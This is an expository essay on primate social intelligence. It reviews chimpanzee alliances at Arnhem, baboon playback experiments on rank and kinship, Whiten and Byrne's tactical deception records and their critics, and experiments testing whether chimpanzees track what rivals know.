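The alliance between Yeroen and Nikkie broke down in July 1980. Luit was climbing a tree towards a receptive female, and Yeroen screamed at him and held out a hand to Nikkie for support. Nikkie walked away, and Yeroen jumped on him from behind and bit him in the back. Two days later the three males fought in their night cage, with nobody watching. Yeroen and Nikkie had many injuries and Luit had one scratch. Afterwards Luit became alpha. De Waal believes that Yeroen and Nikkie had fought each other, and that Luit rose because neither could restrain him alone. He sees their alliance as a "deal" in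 which Yeroen kept Nikkie in power in return for a share of the matings, and which Yeroen ended when Nikkie stopped keeping his side.

For the next ten weeks, the males seemed to try out every possible partnership except one between Yeroen and Luit. If Yeroen and Nikkie entered a night cage together, Luit refused to go into his own and sometimes attacked the keeper through the bars. Yeroen reacted the same way when Luit and Nikkie got together. After about seven weeks of separating them, the staff let the males decide whether to share a cage. On the night of 12 September, Luit suffered terrible wounds, and he died the following evening. Nikkie was unhurt and Yeroen had only superficial injuries. Luit was at least as strong as either of them, so de Waal concludes that they must have attacked him together.

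When the two survivors rejoined the group, Luit's main female ally, Puist, drove Nikkie up a tree and kept him there for at least ten minutes. Dandy, the fourth male, began to seek out Yeroen, and the two later formed a pact of their own. Times Higher Education reports that after Nikkie had gone, the chimpanzees were watching an old documentary when a life-sized image of him appeared on the wall, and Dandy ran screaming into Yeroen's lap.

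De Waal's figures support his account of how the alliance changed. Before the July fight, Yeroen and Nikkie spent 53% of their time within two metres of each other. That share fell during Luit's brief reign and rose to 84% after his death. Crowding alone cannot explain the violence, since the males had spent nearly 800 nights in the same quarters without a fight. But this is one case from a captive colony, and no one saw either of the night fights. De Waal says there is no way to know whether Yeroen and Nikkie meant to remove Luit as a rival or attacked him out of blind frustration.

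Some of the males' choices would also need little calculation. A male who always helped the weaker of two rivals would have supported Nikkie against Luit without planning to gain power through him. This rule has more trouble explaining why Yeroen attacked Nikkie, the partner who had refused to help, rather than the rival in the tree.

### What baboons know about each other

The Arnhem males needed to remember companions, ranks and past help, which Byrne considers the minimum for social life. He also emphasises "triadic" relationships, which involve three animals, because third parties often decide who wins a conflict. An animal that knows only its own friends and enemies cannot predict which third parties will get involved.

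Monkeys sometimes behave as if they know who is related to whom. Byrne describes a "monkey vendetta", in which a high-ranking animal attacks a monkey and a relative of the victim then attacks one of the aggressor's lower-ranking relatives. It is hard to rule out other explanations for such incidents in the field, so researchers have turned to playback experiments. They hide a loudspeaker near an animal, play recorded calls that imitate an encounter between others, and watch how the animal reacts.

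*Primate social knowledge and the origins of language* (Seyfarth and Cheney, 2007) describes a series of these experiments with wild baboons in Botswana's Okavango Delta. The group had about 80 members, including 20 to 25 adult females. Female baboons stay in the group where they were born, and daughters take ranks close to their mothers'. Families therefore form a hierarchy in which every female in a higher-ranking family outranks every female in a lower-ranking one. The experiments are possible because each animal has a recognisable voice and because, in a quarrel, only the higher-ranking animal gives threat-grunts and only the lower-ranking one screams or gives fear-barks.

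One experiment tested whether baboons know each other's ranks. They heard either a normal quarrel, with the higher-ranking female grunting and the lower-ranking one giving fear-barks, or a quarrel with the roles reversed. They looked towards the loudspeaker for longer when the roles were reversed. In a control condition, the researchers kept the reversed roles but added grunts from a third female who outranked both. The fear-barks now had a possible explanation, and the baboons did not look for as long, so they were not just reacting to an unusual combination of voices.

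In an experiment on kinship, the researchers waited until two unrelated females were sitting together and then played the sounds of a fight. If the fight involved a relative of the higher-ranking female, the lower-ranking female looked at her. If it involved a relative of each, they looked at each other, and the higher-ranking female was more likely to displace the other in the next few minutes. A fight between animals unrelated to either had little effect.

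Bergman, Beehner and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Classification by Rank and Kinship in Baboons* (2003), tested whether baboons combine the two kinds of knowledge. Adult females heard one of three kinds of quarrel:

- a quarrel consistent with the hierarchy;
- a reversal within a family, such as the third-ranking female of family B threatening the first-ranking one;
- a reversal between families, such as a female of family C threatening one of family B.

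According to *Who's who on the savannah* in The Pennsylvania Gazette, a rank reversal between sisters affects only their own family, while a reversal between families can change the standing of every female in both. If baboons understand the hierarchy as one of families, the reversal between families should surprise them more. They did react more strongly to it, and only weakly to the other two. Because females from different families might also be further apart in rank, Bergman and colleagues controlled for that distance by choosing callers from families of different sizes.

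Knowing how the families rank would save a baboon a lot of learning. In a group with 25 adult females, each has 24 female companions, who form 276 pairs. A baboon who knows the ranking can predict which female will give way in most of these pairs without having seen the two quarrel.

Baboons also use knowledge of kinship after a fight. In another experiment that Seyfarth and Cheney describe, females who had recently been threatened heard a friendly grunt from one of the aggressor's close relatives. Over the next hour, they behaved less submissively towards both the aggressor and the relative who grunted, but not towards the rest of that family. A grunt from an unrelated high-ranking female did not have this effect.

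These experiments are stronger evidence than the Arnhem story that primates know about relationships between others, because the researchers controlled what each animal heard. They do not show that baboons can plan an alliance, and members of a group may differ in what they know. In similar playbacks with wild vervet monkeys, females reacted to reversals among both males and females, while males and juveniles showed no sign of noticing reversals among females.

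### Do social bonds pay?

Social knowledge can evolve through alliances only if success in social life affects survival or reproduction. Roberts and Roberts (2025), in *How can we use social network analysis*, cite Joan Silk's research on female baboons, which found that those who groomed more and spent more time close to others had more surviving offspring. Silk, Susan Alberts and Jeanne Altmann reported this link in 2003 from 16 years of records in Kenya, and it held after they accounted for the mothers' rank. In a separate long-term study of the baboon subspecies found in Botswana, females with stronger and more stable bonds lived longer, and their infants survived better.

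*Early-life paternal relationships predict adult female survival in wild baboons* (2025) also links a female baboon's survival in adulthood to her relationship with her father when she was young. In mountain gorillas, however, *Social adversity in early life has minimal, predominantly positive long-term consequences* (2026) reports that early hardship had little lasting effect on social behaviour, and that the effects it did have were mostly beneficial.

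The baboon findings are correlations, so good health might lead to both more friends and a longer life. They also don't show that cleverer animals do better socially, which Humphrey's argument requires. A female may have strong bonds because she is good at managing relationships, or because she was born into a large family.

### Could simple rules be enough?

In *Social brains, simple minds* (2007), Louise Barrett, Peter Henzi and Drew Rendall argued that researchers too readily see primate social life in human terms. An observer with years of notes can turn a series of encounters into a story about long-term strategy, but the animals may be responding only to what is in front of them. The three wanted researchers to pay more attention to how an animal's body and surroundings guide its behaviour, which would leave less for its mind to work out. Barrett has since developed this approach further,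 most recently with Robert Barton in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025).

Henzi and Barrett (2002) show how an apparently sophisticated exchange could work in this way. Female baboons are keen to handle other females' infants, and they groom the mothers to get access. The amount of grooming given in exchange varies with the two females' ranks. A female who far outranks the mother can handle the infant without grooming her. Neither female needs to keep track of past favours, because both can respond to each other's rank and to the infant in front of them.

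Hopper and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Christèle Borgeaud and Redouan Bshary tested whether monkeys anticipate the benefits of grooming. They trained 17 female vervet monkeys from three wild groups in South Africa to each recognise her own food box by its colours. An experimenter opened each box by remote control only when its owner touched it. The researchers could create a conflict between a dominant female and a subordinate by placing two boxes one to five metres apart.

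Borgeaud and Bshary already knew from earlier trials that grooming brings benefits. A dominant female was more tolerant of a subordinate who had groomed her within the past hour. Females were also more likely to back a recent grooming partner in a conflict if the opponent ranked below both of them. A subordinate who understood this should have approached her box more boldly after grooming the dominant, but the researchers found no such effect. Dominant females did start more conflicts when a recent grooming partner was nearby, but they also did so when other females who outranked the subordinate were nearby. The monkeys therefore exchanged grooming for tolerance and support but showed no sign of anticipating these benefits.

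The result is weak evidence that vervets lack such foresight. The sample was small, and the boxes stood so close together that aggression was common regardless of what had happened before, which may have discouraged subordinates from approaching. Grooming does not always bring a quick benefit in other monkeys, either. Female rhesus macaques were no more responsive to an unrelated female's calls for help if she had recently groomed them, and grooming did not make Barbary macaques more tolerant around food shortly afterwards.

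De Waal replies more generally, on the page hosted by Emory University, that when two closely related species behave similarly, it is simpler to explain their behaviour in the same way. This is a reasonable argument for taking chimpanzee politics seriously, but people can also form alliances out of habit or liking. We therefore can't infer from the similarity how much planning either species does.

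Different alliances demand different things of a primate's mind. When a female vervet joined a fight in the box experiments, she always supported the higher-ranking opponent. That choice is fairly safe, and she only needs to know which opponent ranks higher. Chimpanzees do not follow this rule so strictly. Yeroen, for example, backed Nikkie against a reigning alpha, and the value of that choice depended on how all three males would behave afterwards.

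Barrett and her colleagues are right that an alliance alone is not evidence of planning or of insight into other minds. But the playback experiments make it hard to argue that monkeys respond only to what is in front of them, because a baboon cannot find a quarrel surprising unless she remembers something about the animals involved.

### Partners who have no choice

An animal can also exploit a companion without forming an alliance. Bobby coerced two youngsters into helping him at the juice fountain, which let him drink faster than he could have alone. Schweinfurth and colleagues, who reported the case, called the youngsters "social tools". Hopper and colleagues mention similar reports of Japanese macaque and orangutan mothers who got their infants to fetch food the mothers couldn't reach, then took it from them.

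Coercion of this kind probably demands less social knowledge than an alliance does. Bobby had to recognise that the youngsters could work the buttons and that he could make them do it. He didn't have to offer them a share or worry that they would join a rival. Nikkie, by contrast, had to keep Yeroen's support, and he lost his position when he failed to. But controlling a companion's actions may require a better grasp of the physical task, since the controlling animal has to work out what another could do from a different position.

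### Alliances outside the primates

Some animals form alliances that seem to require little strategic choice. A male lion can rarely hold a pride alone against a group of rivals, so almost any partner is better than none. About 42% of male lion coalitions include unrelated males.

Male bottlenose dolphins have a more complicated system. They guard females in small alliances, some of which last more than ten years. Two of these alliances may also join forces against other males, and these larger partnerships change more often. A male may therefore have to keep track of relations between alliances as well as between individuals. Dolphins show that complex alliances do not require a primate brain, but they are less useful for testing whether such alliances require a large brain, because dolphins have large brains too.

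Spotted hyenas are a closer match for baboons, since they also live in groups with ranked families. Anne Engh and colleagues reported in 2005 that a hyena joining a fight usually supports the higher-ranking animal. After a fight, hyenas were also more likely than usual to attack their opponent's relatives, much as in Byrne's monkey vendetta. Hyenas and baboons probably did not inherit this way of life from a common ancestor, so if both keep track of who is related to whom, they probably evolved the ability separately. We would expect that if living among ranked families selects for it.

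## How do primates deceive one another, and how good is the evidence?

Baboons know who is likely to defend whom, and some seem to exploit this. In one chacma baboon group, a young juvenile called PA approached an adult female, ML, who was feeding on a patch of loosened turf. ML made no threat, but PA screamed. The group's only adult male came running, ML retreated, and PA took over the patch. The same thing happened two minutes later and again five minutes after that. The third time, the male chased ML for 20 metres and lunged as though to bite her.

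Byrne and Whiten saw this and several similar incidents, and in 1985 they coined the term "tactical deception" for them. The word "tactical" distinguishes such behaviour from camouflage and mimicry. An insect that mimics a wasp looks like one all the time, but a juvenile baboon usually screams because another animal has attacked it. The scream misleads others only when the juvenile hasn't been attacked.

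### How the records were collected

*Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) defines tactical deception as an animal's use of an act from its normal repertoire in a different context from the usual, honest one, so that a familiar companion is likely to misread the act and the actor benefits. The definition also requires the deceptive use to be rare, because companions who meet every day would soon stop believing a frequent liar.

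They dropped rarity and familiarity from the definition after other researchers objected. The psychologist Robert Mitchell pointed out that a bluff can be common if ignoring a true signal might be fatal, and that some birds give more false alarms than true ones. The revised definition covers any act from the actor's normal repertoire that another individual is likely to misinterpret in a way that benefits the actor. Neither version requires the actor to intend to deceive or to understand that others can be wrong.

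Primatologists often told each other stories of deception but seldom published them, because each had seen only a few cases and a few anecdotes are hard to defend in a journal. Whiten and Byrne hoped that pooling these cases would reveal a pattern. They sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists, most of them members of the International Primatological Society, and received 75 records. They kept all of these, including some they doubted, and added the few published cases they could find.

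They then sorted the records by what the deceiver achieved. This gave five classes, which they divided into thirteen subclasses.

| Class | Subclasses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Hiding something from view; keeping quiet; not looking at something desirable | A gorilla sees a vine she likes, grooms herself until the others have passed, then climbs up to get it |
| Distraction | Looking away; looking away while calling; leading others away; friendly contact | A female baboon grooms a male until he lolls back, then snatches his antelope carcass |
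| Creating an image | Seeming harmless; seeming friendly | A chimpanzee holds out her hand as if to make peace, then grabs her opponent |
| Using a social tool | Misleading a helper about one's own dealings with the target; misleading a helper about another animal's dealings with the target; misleading the target about one's own dealings with a third animal | PA screams, and the adult male drives ML off the food |
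| Deflection | Turning the target against a bystander | A young macaque, surprised at food by a high-ranking male, attacks a female nearby, and the male joins the chase |

In the last two classes, the deceiver needs a third animal. PA's trick worked only because the male was ready to defend a juvenile. All three times, PA screamed when possible helpers were nearby but out of sight, so they could not see that ML had done nothing.

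### Four cases

The ethologist Hans Kummer contributed an observation of hamadryas baboons, which live in small units led by one adult male. The leader often does not tolerate a female grooming another male. Kummer watched a female take 20 minutes to shift about two metres, without getting up, to a place behind a rock about 50 centimetres high, where she began to groom a younger male. From a cliff above them, Kummer judged that the leader could see her tail, her back and the top of her head, but not her arms or face. The young male was bent low behind the rock. The leader could therefore see that she was there, but probably not what she was doing.

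Byrne and Whiten reported one case from the baboons they studied. A young male, ME, had attacked a juvenile, whose screams brought several adults running over a hill, calling aggressively. ME stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley, as baboons do when they notice a predator or another group. The adults stopped, looked the same way and did not attack him. The observers searched the valley with binoculars and found no predator or other baboons.

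Jane Goodall described a young chimpanzee called Figan, who had gotten only a couple of bananas while in a large group. He suddenly got up and walked away, and the others followed. Ten minutes later he came back alone and took his share. Goodall thought this might have been a coincidence the first time, but Figan did it again and again.

In the remaining case, a chimpanzee may have seen through a deception. Frans Plooij watched a chimpanzee waiting alone beside a metal box of bananas that researchers opened from a distance. Just as the box opened, another chimpanzee appeared at the edge of the clearing. The first quickly closed the box, walked a few metres away and sat down as if nothing had happened. The newcomer left, but hid behind a tree and watched. When the first chimpanzee reopened the box, the newcomer came out, displaced him and ate the bananas. The psychologist Irwin Bernstein asked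 why a dominant animal would hide when it could have taken over the box. Plooij replied that the researchers did not open boxes while two chimpanzees were present, so chasing the other away would not have produced food.

### What a deceiver needs to know

These animals could have succeeded without understanding why their tricks worked. So for each case, Whiten and Byrne asked whether the deceiver was taking into account what another animal could see or only following a simpler rule.

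The hamadryas female left her back in the leader's view but kept her hands out of it, so her position seemed to depend on what he could see from where he sat, not just on whether she could see him. Whiten and Byrne found this more convincing than a case from Arnhem in which a chimpanzee, courting a female, dropped his hands over his erection when an older male came round the corner. A simple habit of covering himself would explain the chimpanzee's gesture.

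They gave more weight to a similar incident involving Luit. He was courting a female when Nikkie, then the top-ranking male, got up and came towards him. Luit sat with his back to Nikkie, looking back and forth between Nikkie and his own penis. He turned round only once his erection had gone. If he had merely been avoiding the sight of Nikkie, he would have had no reason to keep checking.

Few records contained this much detail. Whiten and Byrne could not say, for example, whether the gorilla who ignored the vine would have looked at it if her companions had been facing the other way. They thought most of the records clearly showed deceit, but that most also left it uncertain whether the deceiver had any idea of the other animal's mind.

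### The case against anecdotes

Twenty-six commentaries appeared with the article, and some commentators doubted that the deceptions had happened at all. Thomas, in *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*, argued that an observer can never be sure of having noticed everything relevant. The baboon that scanned the horizon might not have been deceiving anyone, because it might have seen something the observers missed or mistaken a rock for a predator. The philosopher Arthur Danto made the same point about ME, who would have behaved the same way if he had been mistaken himself.

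Thomas also complained that observers had mixed their conclusions into their descriptions. According to one record, female baboons approach mothers and "pretend" to be interested in grooming them when they are really after the infant. Without the interpretation, all that remains is that a female grooms a mother and then touches her infant.

Humphrey was among the doubters. Dian Fossey had reported that a low-ranking gorilla built six nests in roughly 40 minutes, each closer to an infant that interested her, until she was sitting beside the infant and a dominant female. Humphrey knew that Fossey herself used to approach gorillas by pretending to build nests, and he suspected that she had read her own trick into the animal's behaviour. Even if the report was accurate, the gorilla might have built the nests because she was torn between approaching and keeping away, since animals in such a conflict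 often do something irrelevant.

Pooling anecdotes also does not correct for people's tendency to remember the successes. Gordon Burghardt quoted the psychologist Edward Thorndike's remark that dogs get lost hundreds of times without anyone noticing, but a dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers becomes a story. Bernstein compared the questionnaire to asking people for dreams that came true. Many would reply, but their replies would be worthless without knowing how many dreams did not come true.

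Whiten and Byrne had seen this problem and suggested a way to deal with it. They reasoned that if the baboon who groomed a male before snatching his antelope groomed his chin in only one minute out of every thousand, the probability that she just happened to do it at such a convenient moment was 1 in 1,000. That figure would be correct only for a moment chosen in advance, whereas the observer reported this one because something remarkable happened in it. If there were 1,000 convenient occasions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of such grooming, the probability of at least one coincidence would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To judge whether a record is surprising, we need to know how many opportunities passed without incident, which the questionnaire did not cover.

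### Could the animals simply have learned what works?

Other commentators accepted that the deceptions occurred but doubted that they required much thought. John Baldwin, a sociologist who had studied how primates learn, described how an animal could acquire a deceptive habit. It first misleads another by accident. If this gets it food or spares it a beating, it becomes more likely to do the same thing again, and it may later try it in similar situations. Punishment could also teach an animal to keep quiet or to avoid looking at food. Figan's trick fits this account well. He may have left the bananas for some unrelated reason, found them unguarded when he returned, and learned to do the same thing again.

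Bennett (1988), in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, explained what it would take to rule out an explanation based on learning alone. Suppose an animal acts because it expects a companion to respond in a certain way. It might believe that the act will change the companion's state of mind and therefore its behaviour. But it might only have learned that the response usually follows the act. We should credit the animal with beliefs about the companion's mind only if they explain its behaviour more economically than the learned connection does.

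Bennett thought few of the records passed this test. ME needed to know only that baboons look where others are looking and don't continue an attack while looking elsewhere. Even the hamadryas female might have thought of the leader's line of sight as a physical fact, much as a hunting animal stays downwind of its prey without wondering what the prey can smell. Bennett did not think repetition made a case less interesting. An animal acts with a goal in mind if it reaches the same result by many different movements in many different circumstances, because no single habit could produce all those movements.

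The female baboon who groomed a male to get his antelope meat comes closest to this. When the same male made another kill, she groomed him again, but this time he kept a hand on the carcass. She stopped grooming and chased his favourite female. He hesitated, then went to defend her, and the first female doubled back and took the meat. Her switch to a quite different method when the first failed is good evidence that she was pursuing a goal, although it comes from a single story about one animal. She needed to know only what the male would do, not what he thought.

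The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had encouraged research on animals' beliefs, explained why good evidence would be hard to find. An animal that deceives another once may have been lucky, but if it repeats the trick many times, it may have formed a habit. A clever deceiver facing clever companions would keep changing its tricks as they caught on, so Dennett recommended following the same animals for a long time.

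The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thought the dispute about learning was partly misguided. She argued that researchers should first decide from an animal's behaviour whether it acts intentionally, and only then investigate how it came to act that way. In her view, discovering that conditioning had produced an intentional act would reveal something interesting about intentions, but would be no reason to deny that the animal had them.

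### Whiten and Byrne's reply

Whiten and Byrne agreed that no single observation could establish that a species deceives intentionally, and that anecdotes were only a starting point for systematic work. They said they had assumed throughout that the animals learned most of their tactics by conditioning, and had credited them with insight into other minds in only a few cases. But they rejected Thomas's view that anecdotes should be excluded. They argued that experimenters can never be sure they have controlled every important variable either, yet nobody concludes that experiments are worthless. They also noted that Thomas had broken his own rule against interpretation when he suggested that the baboons might have been playing "follow the leader".

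Their best argument was that different observers had independently described the same tactics. For instance, several people had seen chimpanzees avoid looking at food that other chimpanzees had not noticed. This agreement makes it less likely that each case was a coincidence or one observer's mistake. It does less to rule out biases the observers shared, since every contributor was asked for examples of deception and had reason to remember them.

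The two published a new questionnaire with their reply. They asked observers how they knew that an animal had been deceived, whether the tactic had occurred before, and whether trial and error could have produced it. They also asked how many hours each observer had spent watching the species.

Byrne later moved closer to the critics. In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), he and Nadia Corp attribute deception to rapid learning and extensive social knowledge, which is much how Byrne explains other social skills. This makes deception less remarkable, but it may still be relevant to the social intelligence hypothesis, because an animal that quickly learns which tricks work on which companions has an advantage over one that learns slowly, whether or not it knows what those companions believe.

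### Which primates deceive most?

If social competition selected for intelligence, we might expect species with larger brains to deceive more. We cannot test this with the 1988 records because researchers had studied some primates much more than others. Baboons, macaques and their close relatives appeared in all thirteen subclasses, chimpanzees in nine and gorillas in two. But 59 questionnaires had gone to people who studied the baboon and macaque group, 12 to those who studied chimpanzees and 10 to those who studied gorillas. The psychologist Peter Smith noticed that the number of subclasses recorded for a group closely followed the number of people asked about it.

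Even experienced observers disagreed about how species compared. De Waal had watched both chimpanzees and macaques. He looked hard for deception in macaques but found little, and what he found was simple. Shirley Strum, who had studied baboons for years, thought baboons might need elaborate social tactics more than wild chimpanzees do. She thought captivity or a supply of bananas made chimpanzee life more like that of baboons. Whiten and Byrne wondered whether each observer considered the species they knew best to be the cleverest.

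A larger catalogue, *Tactical deception in primates: the 1990 database*, followed. In *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, Byrne and Whiten (1992) used these records to compare groups of primates, adjusting for how much researchers had studied each one. Baboons and especially chimpanzees had more records than expected, while lemurs and their relatives had none. Records suggesting that a deceiver took account of others' intentions came mainly from great apes, especially chimpanzees. Records suggesting that it took account of what others could see came from a wider range of monkeys and apes.

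This ranking looks like what we would expect if deception requires intelligence. But Byrne and Whiten attributed the differences mainly to life on the savannah and a larger neocortex, which they linked to larger bodies, rather than to any particular kind of society. Their conclusion gave ecology a bigger role than the simplest form of the hypothesis would suggest.

In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, Byrne and Corp used the catalogue to calculate how often different species deceive. The study covered 18 species from all the main primate branches, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*. Species with a larger neocortex deceived more often, but group size had no significant effect. The University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* presented the result as the first demonstration that brain size has "a direct pay-off in social skill".

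The finding supports one part of the argument, the link between larger brains and social manipulation, but it is weaker evidence about why brains grew. If larger groups had selected for larger brains because they demand more manipulation, we might also expect more deception in larger groups, which Byrne and Corp did not find. Group size may be a poor measure of how demanding a society is. Another possibility is that brains grew for some other reason and deception was one of their uses.

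### Brains or cooperation?

McNally and Jackson reached a different result in 2013, when they tested their game's prediction that species with more forms of cooperation deceive more. They added cases published since 1990 to the catalogue and assembled data on 24 species: three prosimians (the group that includes lemurs), seven New World monkeys, ten Old World monkeys and four apes. They gave each species a cooperation score from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young.

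They then tried to predict the rate of deception from three variables at once: this cooperation score, the neocortex ratio (the volume of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain) and the number of scientific papers on the species, a proxy for research effort. With only 24 species, they could not reliably estimate the effect of shared ancestry, so they assumed it had its full effect. They added one to the deception rate before taking its logarithm, because the rate is zero for some species.

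| Predictor | Free-ranging animals only | Captive animals included |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation score | 0.96 (p = 0.010) | 0.72 (p = 0.005) |
| Neocortex ratio | 0.83 (p = 0.20) | −0.04 (p = 0.93) |

If these are natural logarithms, each additional form of cooperation multiplies the deception measure by about 2.6 among free-ranging animals. The neocortex ratio did not significantly predict deception once the model included the cooperation score, and the results were similar when McNally and Jackson used absolute neocortex volume instead.

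This does not refute Byrne and Corp. In the free-ranging data, the estimate for the neocortex ratio is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.63, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.1, which is consistent with either no effect or a large one. The near-zero estimate in the full data is harder to reconcile with an important role for the neocortex, though captive animals may not deceive at the same rate as wild ones. If species with a larger neocortex also tend to cooperate in more ways, part of the effect Byrne and Corp attributed to the neocortex could be due to cooperation.

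The cooperation score is crude as well. A species that forms coalitions every day gets the same point as one that has done so a few times. Someone who has watched a species for years is more likely to have seen both food sharing and deception, and adjusting for the number of published papers only partly corrects for this. McNally and Jackson called their comparison initial support rather than an authoritative test, because the deception records were almost entirely anecdotal.

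Both comparisons therefore have the same weaknesses as the catalogue. Researchers can correct statistically for the number of people watching each species, but not for what those people expected to see. An observer who thinks chimpanzees are cunning may report behaviour as deception that an observer of lemurs would ignore. That bias alone could produce a link between deception and large brains.

### Counting false alarms

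More recent studies avoid some of these problems by choosing one kind of deception in advance and recording how often it happens. False alarm calls suit this approach because a researcher can check for predators and note who calls, when, and what the others do.

Brandon Wheeler put food on raised platforms for wild tufted capuchin monkeys in Argentina, and reported in 2009 that low-ranking monkeys gave most of the false alarm calls. They have the most to gain because they get little food while dominant monkeys are present. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) notes that these false calls have limited success because listeners often ignore alarm calls when competing for food.

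The listeners might be hearing a difference between true and false alarms, or they might be taking the situation into account. To find out, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt compared the sounds of the two kinds of call and then played recordings to the monkeys when there was no food to compete for. The calls differed very little, and the monkeys reacted to false alarms about as often as to real ones. The situation therefore seems to matter more than the sound. Taking the situation into account could be a defence against deception, but the monkeys may simply pay less attention to any call while they are competing for food.

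Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, looked for an arms race between deceivers and their victims. They filmed a free-ranging band at feeding sites with ten cameras so they could identify each caller. The monkeys did use deceptive alarms, and adult females were the most likely to do so. The other monkeys responded to alarms more often when competition was high, whereas capuchins often ignore them. Wang and colleagues found no direct evidence that the monkeys had any defence against deceptive alarms.

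Compared with the questionnaires, these studies are much better evidence that false alarms help the caller. But they reveal little about what the caller understands, since a monkey could learn from experience that an alarm makes others leave the food.

### Hiding from a rival

Systematic observation has also weakened the case for deception in stories of secret mating. Macaques with access to screens seldom mated near them, and when they did, they did not consistently keep the screen between themselves and the top-ranking male. Females and lower-ranking males did stay further away from him during sexual behaviour than at other times, but a macaque can learn that mating near him leads to trouble without working out what he can see. This does not disprove Kummer's account of the hamadryas female, but it shows why we would want to know how often she sat behind rocks when she had nothing to hide.

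The evidence from chimpanzees is more suggestive. In *Chimpanzee uses manipulative gaze cues to conceal and reveal information*, a low-ranking chimpanzee knew where food was hidden and had to search alongside a dominant one. The researchers measured how her gaze and the dominant's movements were related over time. She avoided looking at the valuable food and drew the dominant towards a less valuable "decoy". Whiten and Byrne had classed this behaviour as concealment and distraction, but here it was measured throughout the search instead of picked out by an observer afterwards. The researchers conclude that chimpanzees understand that others can exploit the direction of their gaze. She might instead have learned from past losses that food she looks at tends to disappear, which would help her predict her rival's behaviour without understanding the rival's mind.

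A male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden seemed to prepare his deceptions in advance. He was known for throwing stones at visitors, who backed away when they saw him getting ready. In 2012 Mathias Osvath and Elin Karvonen reported that he had begun to hide stones under heaps of hay and behind logs, close to where visitors stood, and to throw them when people came within range. Few other cases of animal deception involve so long a gap between preparing the trick and using it. But the evidence comes from a single captive animal, and he was deceiving humans rather than other chimpanzees. After a first ambush succeeded, perhaps partly by luck, he would have had good reason to repeat it.

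## Do apes and monkeys understand that another animal can be misled?

The chimpanzee at Furuvik may have wanted visitors to think he was unarmed, or he may only have learned that they come closer when they see no stones. Most field records of deception leave the same doubt. Since the late 1970s, researchers have therefore tested apes and monkeys in situations where an animal that understands other minds should behave differently from one that doesn't.

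### Four ways to read a scream

An animal can mislead others through its appearance alone, through an unthinking habit that Bennett calls a "drill", or on purpose. Even deliberate deception requires a theory of mind only if the animal is trying to influence what its companion believes, not just what the companion does.

Dennett turned distinctions like these into a scale in a 1983 article. Philosophers call a mental state intentional if it is about something, as beliefs and desires are. Dennett's "orders of intentionality" count how many such states are nested inside one another. When the young baboon PA screamed and the adult male drove ML off her patch of turf, the scream could have involved any order of intentionality.

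| Order | What the animal has in mind | PA's scream |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No beliefs or desires behind the act | PA screams from fear whenever a larger animal is close |
| First | Beliefs and desires, but none about other minds | PA wants the male to chase ML away |
| Second | A belief or desire about another's belief or desire | PA wants the male to believe that ML attacked |
| Third | A belief or desire about what one animal thinks is in another's mind | PA wants the male to believe that ML wants to hurt PA |

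The scream sounds the same in every case. An animal that deliberately gives another a false belief must reach at least the second order, so an experiment has to distinguish that order from the first.

### The selfish trainer

In 1979 Woodruff and Premack tested whether four young chimpanzees could learn to mislead a person. Each chimpanzee knew which of two containers held food but could not reach it. A trainer who did not know where the food was chose a container based on the chimpanzee's cues. A cooperative trainer handed over any food he found, while a selfish one kept it, so the chimpanzee did better if the selfish trainer chose wrongly.

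The chimpanzees helped the cooperative trainer find the food. With the selfish trainer, they gradually learned to withhold their cues, and some eventually directed him to the empty container. When the trainers gave the cues instead, the chimpanzees learned not to trust the selfish one.

The chimpanzees learned over many trials to point a rival to the wrong container, and each success brought them food. They needed to discover only that pointing to the empty container gets them food when this particular man is in the room. That is a first-order achievement at most, even though the behavior looks very much like lying.

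### Food that a rival cannot see

Other early experiments made chimpanzees look less capable than the field records suggested. Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let them beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees chose correctly when the other person had her back turned, but begged from either when she had a bucket over her head.

According to Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), researchers came to suspect the tests because almost all the failures came from experiments in which a chimpanzee had to communicate cooperatively with a human, whereas many of the promising field observations involved competition between chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that normally has to fight for food may not understand a person who offers to help it find some.

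Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, therefore made chimpanzees compete for food. (Conspecifics are members of the same species.) A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee waited in rooms on either side of a third room, where an experimenter put down two pieces of food. The dominant took nearly all the food it could see and reach. In some trials, one piece lay on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. Subordinates went for this piece much more often than for one both animals could see.

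The subordinates might simply have waited to see where the dominant was heading. To rule this out, the researchers gave them a small head start, so they had to choose before the dominant came in. The subordinates still preferred the hidden piece.

A rival can also know about food that it can no longer see. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, tested whether chimpanzees take this into account. Twelve chimpanzees took part, nine of them as subordinates, in 33 pairs with 16 trials each. The experimenters put one piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of two cloth barriers. The dominant could not see the fruit at the moment of choice in any condition, and the conditions differed only in what it had seen earlier:

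- An informed dominant had watched the experimenters hide the fruit and, in some trials, move it to the other barrier.
- An uninformed dominant had seen nothing, because its door was shut.
- A misinformed dominant had seen the fruit go behind one barrier, but its door was shut when the experimenters moved the fruit to the other.

Subordinates got more food when their dominant rival was uninformed or misinformed than when it was informed. In each comparison, eight of the nine subordinates did better when the dominant lacked accurate information, and the ninth did equally well. In a second experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced a dominant who had watched with another who had not, and the subordinates adjusted, so they were keeping track of which rival had seen what.

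In a third experiment, the subordinates could choose between two hidden pieces of food. The dominant had seen the experimenters hide only one of them, but the subordinates showed no consistent preference. Hare and his colleagues attributed this to a change in how the animals were competing. The explanation is reasonable, but they reached it after seeing the result.

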